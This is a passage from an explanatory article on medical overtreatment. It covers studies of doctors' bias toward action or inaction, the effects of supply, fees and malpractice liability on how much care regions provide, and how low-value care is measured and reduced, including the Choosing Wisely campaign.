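The examinations may therefore have revealed almost nothing about which children needed surgery. The doctors may instead have compared the children with one another and picked the worse half of each group they saw. According to Time's *Doctor, Spare the Scalpel*, Bakwin attributed about 80 deaths a year from anaesthetic overdoses, and many cases of pneumonia and polio, to enthusiasm for the operation.

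The study is weaker evidence of a bias toward action than it looks. The association re-examined only the children whom doctors had judged not to need surgery, so disagreement between doctors could only add operations. If new doctors had also examined the 174 children whom the first group chose for surgery, they might have decided that more than half did not need it.

Ayanian and Berwick (1991), in *Do physicians have a bias toward action?*, wrote case descriptions for three paediatric decisions: whether to put drainage tubes in a child's eardrums, whether to order an X-ray, and whether to send the child to an emergency room. One group of paediatricians rated how likely they were to act in each case. Other doctors then judged both the lowest-rated and the highest-rated cases.

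If doctors disagreed only at random, the new opinions should have moved towards the middle, with more action in the low-rated cases and less in the high-rated ones. In the low-rated cases, the new doctors were more inclined to insert ear tubes (p = 0.004) and perhaps to order X-rays (p = 0.076, which could more easily be chance). In the high-rated cases, they were no less inclined to act. A bias toward action would produce this pattern, but Ayanian and Berwick report no such shift for emergency referrals, and the doctors were judging written cases rather than treating real patients.

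### Overuse or bias?

Patients can get too much care even if their doctors have no bias toward acting, since the doctors may be misinformed or their hospital may pay them for each operation. Foy and Filippone set out to prove that the bias also exists, using a series of arguments of the form "if these facts hold, intervention bias exists". Their paper's keywords include medical reversal, in which doctors give up an established practice because better studies show that it doesn't work, and positive-outcome bias, which is journals' preference for studies with positive results.

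One can build a conditional argument from medical reversal in three steps:

1. If the profession weighed acting and not acting evenly, it would adopt useless treatments about as often as it rejected useful ones.
2. It adopts useless treatments much more often than it rejects useful ones.
3. Therefore it doesn't weigh them evenly.

Doctors have adopted many useless treatments and some deadly ones. They used to give certain drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats after a heart attack. When researchers finally tested two of these drugs against a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo. Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed ten years of the New England Journal of Medicine and found 363 articles that tested an established practice, of which 146 contradicted the practice and 138 supported it.

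But step 2 also requires counting the useful treatments that doctors wrongly rejected. Researchers seldom run trials of treatments that nobody uses, so most of these mistakes stay hidden.

A doctor with no preference for acting will still adopt too many treatments if they trust journals that exaggerate how well treatments work. Journals can do this by favouring positive results. Emerson and colleagues (2010) sent reviewers at orthopaedic journals one of two versions of an invented study of antibiotics, identical except for the result. When the study reported that extra antibiotics worked, 97% of reviewers recommended publication, compared with 80% when it reported no difference.

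Foy and Filippone could reply that their definition covers the medical community as well as individual doctors, and that journals belong to that community. On that reading the argument works fairly well, but it supports only the claim that the medical system as a whole is biased toward action. Experiments are needed to find out whether an individual doctor who knows the true odds would still prefer to act.

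### When people would rather do nothing

The best-known experiments found a preference for inaction. Ritov and Baron (1990) asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 in every 10,000 children, and a vaccine that would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. The vaccine would improve a child's chance of survival as long as it killed fewer than 10 in 10,000. Many people demanded a much lower risk, about 5 deaths in 10,000 on average.

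This is omission bias, and Spranca, Minsk and Baron (1991) showed that it also affects moral judgements of people who mean harm. In one of their stories, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before a match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in the restaurant's salad dressing. In one version he recommends the dressing. In another, the opponent orders it himself and the player says nothing. Many participants judged the player to be more immoral when he recommended the dressing, although his intention and the outcome were the same in both versions.

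*Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* describes omission bias as robust in the medical choices patients make for themselves and guardians make for children. If people are this reluctant to cause harm by acting, it seems odd that doctors would be too quick to operate.

### Goalkeepers who dive

In *Action bias among elite soccer goalkeepers*, Bar-Eli, Azar and colleagues (2007) studied people who act too readily despite long practice and large rewards for success. A penalty kick reaches the goal in 0.2 to 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a direction before seeing where the ball is going. In 286 penalties from top competitions, goalkeepers dived left or right 94% of the time. They stopped 13% of the kicks when they dived and 33% when they stayed in the centre.

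The 33% comes from only 18 kicks, though, and 10 of those happened to go down the middle, an unusually large share. A fairer estimate starts from where players kicked in the whole sample. They aimed at the centre 28.7% of the time, and goalkeepers who stayed there stopped 60% of those kicks, so a goalkeeper who always stayed put could expect to stop:

0.287 × 0.60 ≈ 17%

The same method gives about 12% for diving left and 11% for diving right. Staying in the centre still looks better, but the margin is modest and depends on six saves. Staying there would also stop working once kickers noticed that goalkeepers were doing it.

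Bar-Eli and colleagues think goalkeepers dive because everybody else does. A goalkeeper who stands still and concedes seems not to have tried, while one who dives the wrong way seems unlucky. Of the 32 top Israeli goalkeepers they surveyed, 25 considered diving more normal than staying in the centre. When asked how bad they would feel about conceding, nearly half gave the worst possible rating whether they had dived or stayed. Among the 15 whose ratings allowed a comparison, 11 would feel worse after staying and 4 after diving, a difference that could be due to chance.

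Cognition and Culture's *The social rationality of footballers* objects that this behaviour is quite rational, because players have good reason to avoid blame as well as goals. That may be true of players, and a doctor who operates to avoid blame may also be acting in rational self-interest, but the patient bears the consequences.

### Which way do doctors lean?

Norm theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dale Miller proposed in 1986, can explain both the bias toward action and the bias toward inaction. A bad outcome feels worse when people can easily imagine a better one, and they find it easiest to imagine undoing whatever was unusual. People normally leave a healthy child alone, so if a child dies after an injection, they think of the injection. Goalkeepers usually dive for a penalty, so if one stands still and concedes a goal, people imagine him diving. Ritov and Baron (1994)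 tested this and found that when people expected action, they judged a bad outcome more harshly if it followed a failure to act.

Acting is usually the norm in a clinic. The patient has come because something is wrong, and she, her family and the doctor's colleagues expect the visit to lead to a test or a prescription. If she gets worse after treatment, the doctor is seen as having tried, but if she gets worse after advice to wait, it is easy to imagine the test that would have caught the problem.

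*Behavioural factors associated with fear of litigation*, a review of research on caesarean sections, found a bias toward action in six studies, where staff tended to operate just to do something when a labour was uncertain. In one survey of 403 Brazilian obstetricians, 67.5% thought that a vaginal birth with complications carried the higher risk of a lawsuit, and 0.5% thought a caesarean did. According to the review, operating without a medical reason doesn't reduce that risk.

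*Unexplained complaints in primary care* (Kiderman, Ilan and colleagues, 2013) also found a strong tendency to act among Israeli family doctors. The doctors were given descriptions of five real patients whose symptoms were odd but not urgent, such as a small numb patch behind the knee. Together, the 100 who responded suggested about 22 different diagnoses for each patient. On average, 87% wanted to order tests, refer the patient or prescribe something, and 13% chose follow-up alone. All five patients had recovered without specific treatment.

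That doesn't make the 87% wrong. Nobody knew in advance that the patients would recover, and one of them, a 69-year-old who had felt sick for a month, could have had a tumour. Kiderman and colleagues also counted a single blood test as action. They showed that these doctors rarely waited, but to show a bias they would have needed to compare each test's likely benefit with its likely harm.

Doctors are sometimes biased toward inaction instead. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* describes a 15-year-old boy who needed a drug against blood clots. His doctors judged the risk of bleeding from the drug to be worse than the risk that a clot would grow and reach his lungs, and on reflection they saw this as omission bias. *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in Surgical Settings* reviews a survey of 1,769 general surgeons, in which the more risk-averse surgeons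 were less likely to recommend an operation for the same patient. In the tuberculosis research on regret, thinking about their own mistakes made doctors want much stronger evidence before treating.

Some evidence comes from real prescriptions. Warfarin thins the blood and prevents strokes in people with a common heart rhythm disorder, but it can cause serious bleeding. Choudhry and colleagues (2006) studied Canadian doctors who had a patient suffer either a major bleed while taking warfarin or a stroke while not taking it. The odds that a doctor would prescribe warfarin to later patients fell by about a fifth after a bleed but hardly changed after a stroke.

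Norm theory can explain all of these results, but partly because one can infer the norm from whatever doctors did, whether they acted too much or held back. Bar-Eli and colleagues avoided this problem by asking goalkeepers what was normal, but researchers studying doctors mostly didn't ask. The studies provide reasonable evidence that doctors act too readily in some situations and too reluctantly in others, but not much evidence yet that norms are the reason. Claiming that doctors are biased toward action everywhere would go well beyond these findings.

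### Why experience does not correct it

One might expect a doctor who treats too many people to learn from the results. But a doctor rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise, as the usual outcomes show:

| | Patient would have been fine anyway | Patient needed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor treats | Patient is well and grateful | Patient is usually well and grateful |
| Doctor waits | Patient is well and soon forgets the advice | Patient gets worse and may blame the doctor |

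Once given, a needless treatment looks just like a necessary one. Any drug Kiderman's doctors suggested would have seemed to work, because all the patients were going to recover anyway. If a treatment causes harm, both doctor and patient can see the harm as necessary for a cure.

Treating nearly everybody also leaves few untreated patients for comparison, which makes it harder to notice that a treatment doesn't work. In *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, teenagers decided whether to give each of a series of imaginary patients a medicine that made no difference to recovery. They gave it in 75% of cases, so they saw relatively few patients recover without it. Others who first had training meant to counter causal illusions gave it in 56% of cases. According to *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention*, the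 training directed their attention to patients who recovered without the medicine, and they were then less likely to believe it worked.

The training also made the teenagers use an effective medicine less often, in 66% of cases instead of 86%. This is harmless in an experiment, because withholding a drug from some patients helps show whether it works. Real patients would miss out on effective treatment, which is a good reason to learn about treatments from randomised trials rather than from each doctor's own practice.

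### The popularity paradox

The same false feedback affects whole screening programmes. In their textbook *Screening* (2007), the British public health doctors Angela Raffle and Muir Gray call this the popularity paradox. The more overdiagnosis a programme causes, the more people believe it saved them, and the more popular it becomes.

In the European prostate screening trial, ERSPC, screening led to about 12 extra diagnoses for each death it prevented over 23 years. If those 12 men and the one whose life was saved all had surgery and did well, all 13 could believe that the test had saved them, though so far only one would be right. A worse programme that caused 24 extra diagnoses per death prevented would have 25 grateful men instead of 13.

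The harm of overtreatment has no identifiable victim. A man who leaks urine after surgery for a harmless cancer may well believe that the surgery saved his life and that the leaking is minor by comparison. By contrast, a man who dies of prostate cancer after his doctor advised against a PSA test is easy to identify, and his family may speak to newspapers.

A telephone survey of 500 American adults by Schwartz and colleagues (2004), published in JAMA, found strong enthusiasm for cancer screening, even among people who had been frightened by a false alarm. Of those surveyed, 87% thought routine cancer screening was almost always a good idea, and 38% had already had a false alarm. More than 40% of the people with a false alarm called it very scary or the scariest time of their lives, but 98% of everyone who'd had one was still glad to have had the test. Given a choice between $1,000 in cash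 and a free whole-body CT scan, 73% of all respondents chose the scan. More than half (56%) wanted to be tested even for cancers that would never cause any problems.

Perhaps some people value knowing, and nobody had to give up any real money. But doctors often draw the wrong conclusion from the same sort of evidence. In Wegwarth and colleagues' (2012) survey of 412 American doctors, most mistook better survival for proof that a test saves lives, and 47% said that finding more cancers in screened people than in unscreened people proves that screening saves lives. Overdiagnosis always increases the number of cancers found, so these doctors would count it as a success.

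Patients change their minds to some extent when they learn about overdiagnosis. In an Australian trial published in The Lancet, Hersch and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 879 women aged 48 to 50 to one of two booklets about mammography. Both booklets covered deaths prevented and false alarms, and one also explained overdiagnosis.

| | With overdiagnosis explained | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Made an informed choice | 24% | 15% |
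| Had a positive attitude to screening | 69% | 83% |
| Intended to be screened | 74% | 87% |

The researchers called a choice informed if the woman knew enough about screening and her intention matched her attitude. Most women still did not meet this standard, largely because the knowledge test included numbers that are hard to remember. When the researchers scored only understanding of the ideas, 50% of women given the fuller booklet made an informed choice, compared with 19% of those given the other.

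The trial measured women's intentions some weeks after they had read the material, and many may later have followed a reminder letter or a doctor's advice instead. Still, some of the enthusiasm for screening evidently depends on not having heard of overdiagnosis, although most of the women who heard of it wanted a mammogram anyway.

### Noticing the bias in a single decision

*Enhancing therapeutic reasoning*, an article on teaching doctors to prescribe, describes a trainee who treats a patient's urinary infection as a kidney infection, which is more serious. He worries more about missing a kidney infection than about the harm the antibiotics could do.

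His reason for treating is the clearest warning, because he cites his own fear of a mistake rather than a fever or pain over the kidney. *Cognitive biases in shoulder surgery decision-making* similarly describes action as a problem when surgeons take it mainly to relieve uncertainty or meet expectations.

Doctors should also be wary when they are more confident in the plan than in the diagnosis. The doctors in Kiderman's study rated their confidence at 5.6 out of 10 for what to do and 4.3 for what was wrong. This gap can be reasonable when the treatment threshold is low, but the doctor should then be able to say roughly how likely the disease is and why that is enough to justify treatment.

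Another sign of this bias is that nobody has worked out what waiting would involve. "Do nothing" sounds negligent next to a course of antibiotics, but the trainee can fairly compare the stronger treatment with a specific plan, such as "Treat the bladder infection, and come back at once if you get a fever." The shoulder surgery article recommends that surgical teams go through a "consider doing nothing" checklist before booking an operation.

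Whether such habits improve decisions is uncertain. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* tested a tool that prompts doctors to check their thinking. Doctors who thought aloud seemed to reason better with it, but a randomised trial didn't confirm the improvement. Many participants may not have used the tool properly, so the trial doesn't rule out a benefit.

A doctor can also take a moment to imagine the opposite norm. The trainee could imagine working in a hospital where everybody treats such patients for a simple bladder infection unless they have a fever. If he would then do so too, the patient's symptoms did not make him choose the stronger treatment. A similar question can help with omission bias. A doctor reluctant to prescribe warfarin because her last patient bled can ask whether she would stop it in a patient already taking it and doing well.

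## Finding what drives overtreatment in a health system: payment, lawsuits and supply

People in some regions get twice as much care as people in others, and individual doctors' bias toward acting doesn't explain the difference. How much care doctors give also depends on how many beds and specialists the area has, how they're paid and how likely patients are to sue. A big city may have many specialists, high fees and frequent lawsuits, so to measure the effect of one, researchers look for a case where it changed and the others didn't.

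### Beds and specialists

Wennberg and Gittelsohn (1973), in *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery*, compared hospital care across Vermont and found large differences between neighbouring communities. Children in Morrisville were more than ten times as likely to have their tonsils removed as children in Middlebury, according to Kent Stater's *Discovering the epidemic of overtreatment*. Differences in illness were an unlikely explanation because Vermont's people were so alike from town to town. Wennberg had set out to find people getting too little care, but he and Gittelsohn concluded that too much care was just as likely.

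He later found similar differences in Maine. Dartmouth Medicine reports that tonsillectomies cost 85 cents per resident in areas where few children had them and $4.55 where they were common.

Regional differences in the rate of a single operation may reflect little more than local doctors' opinions of it. Wennberg and his colleagues at Dartmouth later described supply-sensitive care, which varies with the local number of beds, specialists and machines more than with patients' needs. Cardiologists have no firm rule for whether to see a stable patient again in three months or six, so one with plenty of free appointments may well choose three. Similarly, a doctor who is unsure whether to admit someone with a chest infection is more likely to do so if the hospital has an empty bed.

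If patients needed the extra care, regions that provide more of it should have better results. Fisher and colleagues (2003) tested this in *The Implications of Regional Variations in Medicare Spending. Part 2*, using patients in Medicare, the American public insurance for people over 65. They followed patients hospitalized for a heart attack, colon cancer or a broken hip. Nearly everyone with these conditions goes to hospital wherever they live, so the patients should have been about equally ill in every region.

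WESA's *Medicare More May Not Be Better* (2003) reports that people in the highest-spending regions got 60% more care than those in the lowest-spending regions, but had slightly higher death rates. In *More health care doesn't mean better health care, report says*, Fisher attributes most of the regional difference to the number of specialists and hospital beds. He estimates that perhaps a third of medical care doesn't necessarily improve health or quality. That estimate assumes that high-spending regions could copy low-spending ones without harming patients, which a comparison between regions can't prove.

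The main objection is that patients in expensive regions may be sicker or want more treatment. Fisher (2009) reports that Medicare spending varied threefold across the United States in 2006, and twofold after adjustment for prices and illness. But researchers usually measure illness by counting the diagnoses in patients' records, and doctors who order more tests make more diagnoses, so patients in high-spending regions can look sicker than they are.

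### Following people who move

Finkelstein, Gentzkow and Williams (2016), in *Sources of Geographic Variation in Health Care*, avoided this problem by studying people who moved. A woman might move from Miami, where Medicare patients get a lot of care, to Minneapolis, where they get much less. If Miami's doctors and hospitals cause the difference, her care should fall to the Minneapolis level as soon as she moves. If the difference exists because people in Miami are sicker or want more treatment, her care should stay the same. If her care falls by half the difference, place and patient matter equally.

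The study used Medicare records from 1998 to 2008 for 2.5 million people, about 500,000 of whom had moved. It adjusted spending for local prices, so that it measured how much care people got, and then estimated this model:

log(care in a year) = patient effect + place effect + adjustments for age, year and time since moving

Patients accounted for 47% of the difference between regions with above-average and below-average use of care (strictly, above and below the median), and places for the other 53%. The split varied with the type of care:

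| Type of care | Share of the difference due to patients |
|---|---|
| Emergency room visits | 71% |
| Preventive care | 61% |
| Any hospital admission | 41% |
| Imaging tests | 14% |
| Diagnostic tests | 9% |

Patients decide whether to go to an emergency room, but doctors decide which tests to order, and nearly all the difference in testing came from the place.

Place also mattered more than patients in some extreme comparisons. People in Miami used about 1.95 times as much care as people in Minneapolis. The model splits this difference into a factor of 1.59 for place and 1.22 for patients, which multiply because the model adds effects on a logarithmic scale (1.59 × 1.22 ≈ 1.95).

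The method would fail if people tended to move to high-care regions just as their health was getting worse. Their care would then probably have risen steeply before the move, but Finkelstein and colleagues found only a slight trend. Care changed sharply in the year of the move and then stayed level for up to nine years. If people had continued treatments they had started in Miami, their care would have fallen gradually.

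The 53% doesn't measure waste, because regions with sicker people may have had good reason to build more hospitals. Place effects were indeed larger where patients were sicker, but also where there were more hospital beds, fewer non-profit hospitals, and more cardiologists who favoured aggressive treatment for dying patients. When the researchers considered all these factors together, the cardiologists' views were still clearly associated with place effects, but the number of beds was not. That analysis covered only 96 regions and can't establish causes, but it suggests that Fisher's explanation gives too much weight to beds and too little to what doctors believe.

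### Fees

Under fee-for-service, a doctor or hospital earns a fee for each visit, test or operation. If a visit brings in $100 and costs the practice $50, a 2% rise in the fee raises the profit by 4%, from $50 to $52. The incentive is stronger for scans, because each extra one costs very little once the practice has bought the machine.

Clemens and Gottlieb (2014), in *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?*, used an administrative change to isolate this incentive, because well-paid and badly paid doctors may also work in different places and treat different patients. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged its 210 payment areas into 89. Fees generally rose in rural areas and fell in cities, although the patients hadn't changed.

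On average, a 2% rise in fees led to about 3% more care. The increase was largest for procedures that are easy to add or postpone, such as cataract surgery, while dialysis and cancer treatment hardly increased. Doctors who weren't radiologists also did more MRI scans. The number of patients stayed about the same, so the extra care went to people who were already seeing a doctor.

American budget officials had assumed that doctors would provide more care when fees fell, to protect their incomes, and would recover 30% to 50% of the cut. Clemens and Gottlieb found the opposite, estimating that a 2% rise in fees led to 3% more care in the long run. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval that runs from no change to almost 6% more care, and an earlier draft of the paper gave 5%. The effect was clearer two to three years after the merger.

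More care isn't necessarily overtreatment. Among heart patients, the extra care had no clear effect on deaths or heart attacks, but the study couldn't rule out a modest benefit or harm. It also examined the effects of changing the size of fees, which isn't the same as replacing fees with a salary.

Hickson and colleagues (1987) tested the effect of payment directly by randomly assigning 18 trainee paediatricians to work for a salary or for a fee per visit. The fee-for-service doctors scheduled 3.69 visits per child and the salaried doctors 2.83. Most of the difference in attended visits came from check-ups of healthy children. The fee-for-service doctors arranged more check-ups than guidelines recommended, but the salaried doctors missed more of the recommended ones, and the salaried doctors' patients went to the emergency room more often. The sample was small and came from one clinic, but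 random assignment makes it hard to attribute the difference to busier doctors choosing to work for fees.

Capitation pays doctors a fixed amount for each patient on their list, however much care the patient gets. Every extra service costs the doctor money, so the danger is doing too little. NCPA's *How Much do Financial Incentives Matter to Physicians?* describes a laboratory experiment in which participants chose how much care to give imaginary patients. Under fee-for-service, they gave more than was best for patients in good or intermediate health. Under capitation, they gave too little to patients in intermediate or poor health. Participants considered the patients' benefit under both systems, and doctors treating real patients might do so more.

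### Lawsuits

Defensive medicine means ordering tests, procedures or visits mainly to reduce the risk of a lawsuit. *Defensive Medicine in Israel* extends the term to avoiding risky patients or procedures, which leads to less care. It cites a Pennsylvania survey in which 93% of doctors in high-risk specialties said they practised defensive medicine. In *Malpractice Liability and Defensive Medicine*, a survey of American neurosurgeons, 72% said they ordered scans purely for defensive reasons.

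Doctors may have some reason to think this works. A review, also titled *Defensive Medicine*, cites a study of hospital care in which doctors who spent an average of $39,379 per admission had a 0.3% yearly risk of a claim, compared with 1.5% for those who spent $19,725. The study doesn't prove that the spending prevented the claims.

Kessler and McClellan (1996), in *Do Doctors Practice Defensive Medicine?*, estimated how much care doctors provide only because patients can sue, which surveys can't measure. They compared states before and after some passed laws that directly limited doctors' liability, such as by capping damages. They studied elderly Medicare patients with serious heart disease in 1984, 1987 and 1990. The laws reduced spending on these patients by 5% to 9%, without substantial effects on deaths or complications.

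States that pass such laws may differ from other states in ways that also affect medical spending. Later studies of the laws have given conflicting results, according to *Association Between US Physician Malpractice Claims Rates and Hospital Admission Rates*, and some found no difference in Medicare costs.

Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, studied American soldiers on active duty, who can't sue over treatment at a military hospital but can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their relatives can sue in both places. Suppose soldiers get 8% less care at military hospitals than at civilian ones, and relatives get 3% less. The 3% reflects how military hospitals work, and the other 5 points can be attributed to immunity from lawsuits. Frakes and Gruber also studied closures of base hospitals, which sent soldiers to civilian hospitals where they could sue.

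Both methods put the reduction in hospital spending at about 5%. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that immunity also reduced diagnostic testing by 22%. There was no sign that patients did worse. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive. Military doctors are more likely than others to earn a salary, and doctors who earn a fee for every test might respond differently to immunity.

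### Why doctors think lawsuits matter more

The surveys measure the share of doctors who practise defensive medicine, not the share of care that is defensive, so their results are compatible with those of the spending studies. If 93% of doctors practise defensive medicine but order only one test in 50 for that reason, defensive tests make up about 2% of all tests. Tests are also cheap compared with operations and hospital stays, so even a large cut in testing saves little money.

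Motives also overlap, so a doctor who no longer fears a lawsuit may still have other reasons to order a scan. David Studdert, who led the Pennsylvania survey, admits in *Practicing defensive medicine not uncommon* that the motives are hard to separate, since a patient's request for a test can make a doctor think of lawsuits.

The measured effect may also be too low. Defensive scans can become routine, as described for back pain in the neurosurgeons' survey, and doctors then keep ordering them even for patients who can't sue. Military doctors treat soldiers and relatives in the same hospitals, and probably don't treat the two groups differently. The studies therefore measure what happens soon after liability changes, and could miss habits that decades of lawsuits have created. Even so, defensive medicine probably accounts for a small part of medical spending, with most estimates in the review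 below 3% of American health costs.

### Working out the cause from the data

Suppose a health authority finds that one region does twice as many spine MRI scans per person as the others. It should first check whether the patients differ, preferably by following people who move in or out, since recorded diagnoses can mislead. If people's scan rates change as soon as they move, the cause is probably local. The authority can then look for these patterns:

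| Likely cause | Where the extra care appears | What changes it |
|---|---|---|
| Supply | Admissions, specialist visits and repeat tests for many illnesses | Beds, clinics or scanners opening or closing |
| Fees | Profitable services that doctors can easily add | A new fee, or a switch to salaries |
| Liability | Tests and admissions to rule out rare but serious disease | A change in patients' right to sue |
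| Habit | One or two procedures, with ordinary rates for the rest | Particular doctors arriving or leaving |

If a region with a high scan rate also has many admissions and specialist visits, supply is a good guess at the cause. If the extra scans come mainly from practices that own a scanner, fees are a more likely cause. If a few doctors order most of the scans, while colleagues in the same building with the same pay order far fewer, habit is the best explanation.

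Changes over time are better evidence than a correlation across regions. *Association of physician malpractice claims rates with admissions for low-risk chest pain* found that American emergency departments admitted more patients with low-risk chest pain in states and years with more malpractice claims. This is consistent with defensive medicine. But the rates of claims and admissions both fell between 2008 and 2017, and two trends can fall together without one causing the other.

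The causes also reinforce one another. A practice may buy a scanner because fees are high, and the scanner then adds to local supply. After a few years, scanning every sore back may seem normal. Cutting the fee then might do little, because the practice already owns the machine and still profits from each scan. An authority that finds two of these patterns together shouldn't assume that one is a mistake.

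### Beyond the United States

Finkelstein and colleagues also cite large regional differences in Britain, in Canada and in US government hospitals for veterans, where doctors earn salaries. Fee-for-service payment therefore can't be the only cause. The 47% and 53% split applies to Americans over 65 with the same public insurance, and could be quite different elsewhere.

The findings on lawsuits probably transfer least between countries, because the rules on who can sue and who has to prove what vary so much. In 2002 China's highest court shifted the burden of proof in malpractice cases from patients to hospitals. *The social justice dilemma of liability allocation in medical damage* links the resulting pressure to defensive medicine and overtreatment, and cites evidence that liability leads doctors to provide more services whatever the payment system.

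South Korea also uses fee-for-service payment, so the American evidence on fees is relevant there, though the effect may differ in size. Clemens and Gottlieb studied small changes in fees that Medicare set and mostly paid, whereas South Korean patients paid for their own thyroid scans. Fees and supply both favoured the scans. But thyroid operations later fell sharply while fee-for-service continued, so doctors' and patients' beliefs about the scans must have mattered too.

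## Reducing low-value care: Choosing Wisely and its measured effects

A health authority that wants its doctors to order fewer unnecessary spine scans has to count those scans to tell whether it is succeeding. This is difficult because insurance claims record that a patient with back pain had a scan, but often not whether she needed it.

### Counting low-value care from insurance claims

In *Measuring Low-Value Care in Medicare* (2014), Aaron Schwartz, Landon and colleagues wrote rules for detecting 26 low-value services and applied them to the 2009 claims of 1.36 million Americans aged 65 or over. Each rule had a broad version and a narrow one. The narrow version misses more low-value care but is less likely to wrongly count care that patients needed.

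*Measuring Health Care Quality and Value* (Schwartz, 2015) uses two rules to count low-value imaging for back pain. The broad rule, which counts all back imaging for low back pain, yielded 12.4 cases per 100 people. The narrow rule yielded 4.5 per 100, because it excludes patients with warning signs such as cancer, injury or fever and counts only imaging within six weeks of the first diagnosis.

The newest estimate comes from MedPAC's *A Data Book* (2026). MedPAC, which advises the US Congress on Medicare, applied 31 such rules to 2023 claims.

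| | 2009, broad | 2009, narrow | 2023, broad | 2023, narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-value services per 100 people | 80 | 33 | 74 | 36 |
| People with at least one | 42% | 25% | 37% | 23% |
| Yearly spending | $8.5 billion | $1.9 billion | $5.9 billion | $2.0 billion |

The two years are only roughly comparable, because the list of services and the diagnosis codes changed in between. The spending figures also leave out any resulting cascades. In 2009 the detected services made up 2.7% of Medicare spending under the broad rules and 0.6% under the narrow ones, but the rules cover only a fraction of low-value care. *Developing indicators for measuring low-value care* assessed 824 Choosing Wisely recommendations and found only 17 measurable from hospital claims.

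Low-value care was common even in the regions that spent the least on it. Regions at the 5th percentile spent $227 per person, and those at the 95th spent $189 more. Bringing every region down to the 5th percentile would therefore leave most of this spending in place.

The rules also misclassify some individual patients' care. *Trends in Low-Value Health Service Use and Spending* cites a comparison with medical records in which similar rules had a median sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 88%. Suppose 200 of 1,000 scans are needless. A rule with that accuracy would flag 160 of them, along with 96 of the 800 justified scans, so 96 of its 256 flags (38%) would be wrong. These errors matter more when deciding whether to pay for one patient's scan than when tracking a trend, if the error rate stays about the same over time.

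Estimates from other countries depend just as heavily on what researchers count. *Primary Care Physician Characteristics and Low-Value Care Provision in Japan* (2025) reports that 10.9% of 2.5 million patients received at least one low-value service in a year. Most of these services were cough medicines and antibiotics for colds, which the American rules don't cover.

### How Choosing Wisely worked

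The ABIM Foundation, an American charity linked to the board that certifies internists, launched Choosing Wisely in 2012. It asked medical specialty societies to list tests and treatments that their members often used without good evidence. Nine societies began with 45 examples, such as imaging for ordinary low back pain, according to the ABIM Foundation's *Choosing Wisely®*. The campaign also gave patients five questions to ask before agreeing to a test or treatment. Following the lists was voluntary, and insurers could keep paying for anything on them.

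By 2023 more than 80 societies had made over 700 recommendations. The foundation has since stopped maintaining the lists and moved its money and staff to a project on trust in health care. It encourages societies to publish their own lists, and ASCP (2024), a pathology society, said it would continue its work against unnecessary testing.

*Improving healthcare value* (Levinson and Leis, 2022) reports that the idea also spread to more than 30 countries. Canada's campaign has continued after the American one ended. The Swiss campaign, called smarter medicine, began in 2014 with lists for outpatient care and later added one for hospitals.

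Critics complained that specialty societies protected their own income. Morden and colleagues pointed out in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2014 that the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons had listed glucosamine supplements and shoe insoles but no major operation. Other societies listed scans that radiologists perform and get paid for.

*Are low-value care measures up to the task?* describes Choosing Wisely's criterion that each service a society lists should fall within its own specialty. A family medicine society can defend listing back scans because family doctors order them, even though they don't perform them, and so are the right people to order fewer.

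The complaint about cheap services is more serious. In MedPAC's broad count, PSA tests in men over 75 were far more common than stents for stable heart disease (11.1 per 100 people against 0.3), but they cost $97 million, compared with $1.17 billion for the stents. Stents, spinal injections and stress tests for stable heart disease accounted for 56% of the spending MedPAC detected. A society could therefore list many cheap tests and save little money, although such tests can still start expensive cascades. Levinson, who led the Canadian campaign, and Leis concede that the lists emphasised "easy wins" rather than the largest causes of waste.

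### Did the lists change what doctors did?

Rosenberg and colleagues (2015) tracked seven services on the Choosing Wisely lists, using claims from about 25 million privately insured people up to 2013. The Hospitalist's *Have the Choosing Wisely campaign recommendations led to changes in practice?* reports declines in two of these services, headache scans and heart imaging.

| Service | Start | End |
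|---|---|---|
| Scans for uncomplicated headache | 14.9% | 13.4% |
| Heart imaging without a history of heart disease | 10.8% | 9.7% |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers for people with high blood pressure, heart failure or kidney disease | 14.4% | 16.2% |
| HPV tests in women under 30 | 4.8% | 6.0% |
| Imaging for low back pain | No clear change | |
| Chest X-rays before surgery | No clear change | |
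| Antibiotics for sinusitis | No clear change | |

The researchers called the effects "marginal", according to *Choosing Wisely in the real world* in Today's Hospitalist. The campaign may not have caused even the two declines, since there was no comparison group of doctors who hadn't seen the lists. However, the data end less than two years after the launch, which is little time for habits to change.

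Daniel Wolfson of the ABIM Foundation told Medical Economics (*Choosing Wisely showing mixed results*) that the findings weren't unexpected. He said the campaign was meant to change attitudes, and that education alone doesn't necessarily change behaviour. A doctor writing in The Incidental Economist (*I don't want to be right about Choosing Wisely*) had expected little because doctors already knew about the problems the recommendations addressed, such as overprescribing antibiotics for sinusitis.

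Later trends were only slightly better. The Lown Institute's *What have we learned after ten years of “Choosing Wisely”?* describes a study in which the share of Medicare patients getting any low-value service fell 2.7 percentage points, to about a third, between 2014 and 2018. Over the same period, doctors prescribed more opioids for back pain and antibiotics for colds.

Cliff and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Choosing Wisely Interventions on Low-Value Medical Services*, reviewed 131 articles to compare active programmes, such as training, feedback to doctors and changes to ordering software, with publicity alone. About 65% of the active programmes achieved the intended result, compared with 13% of attempts that only publicised the recommendations. Programmes that combined several methods succeeded more often than those that used one (77% against 47%).

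These percentages measure how many projects succeeded, not how much care each one cut. They are probably too high, because hospitals have more reason to publish successes than failures, and only 17% of the studies had a control group.

### Prompts, peer comparison and defaults

Meeker and colleagues (2016) published a controlled trial in JAMA that tested three methods for reducing antibiotic prescriptions for colds and other infections that antibiotics don't help. They randomly assigned 47 primary care practices in Boston and Los Angeles, with 248 clinicians, to various combinations of the methods.

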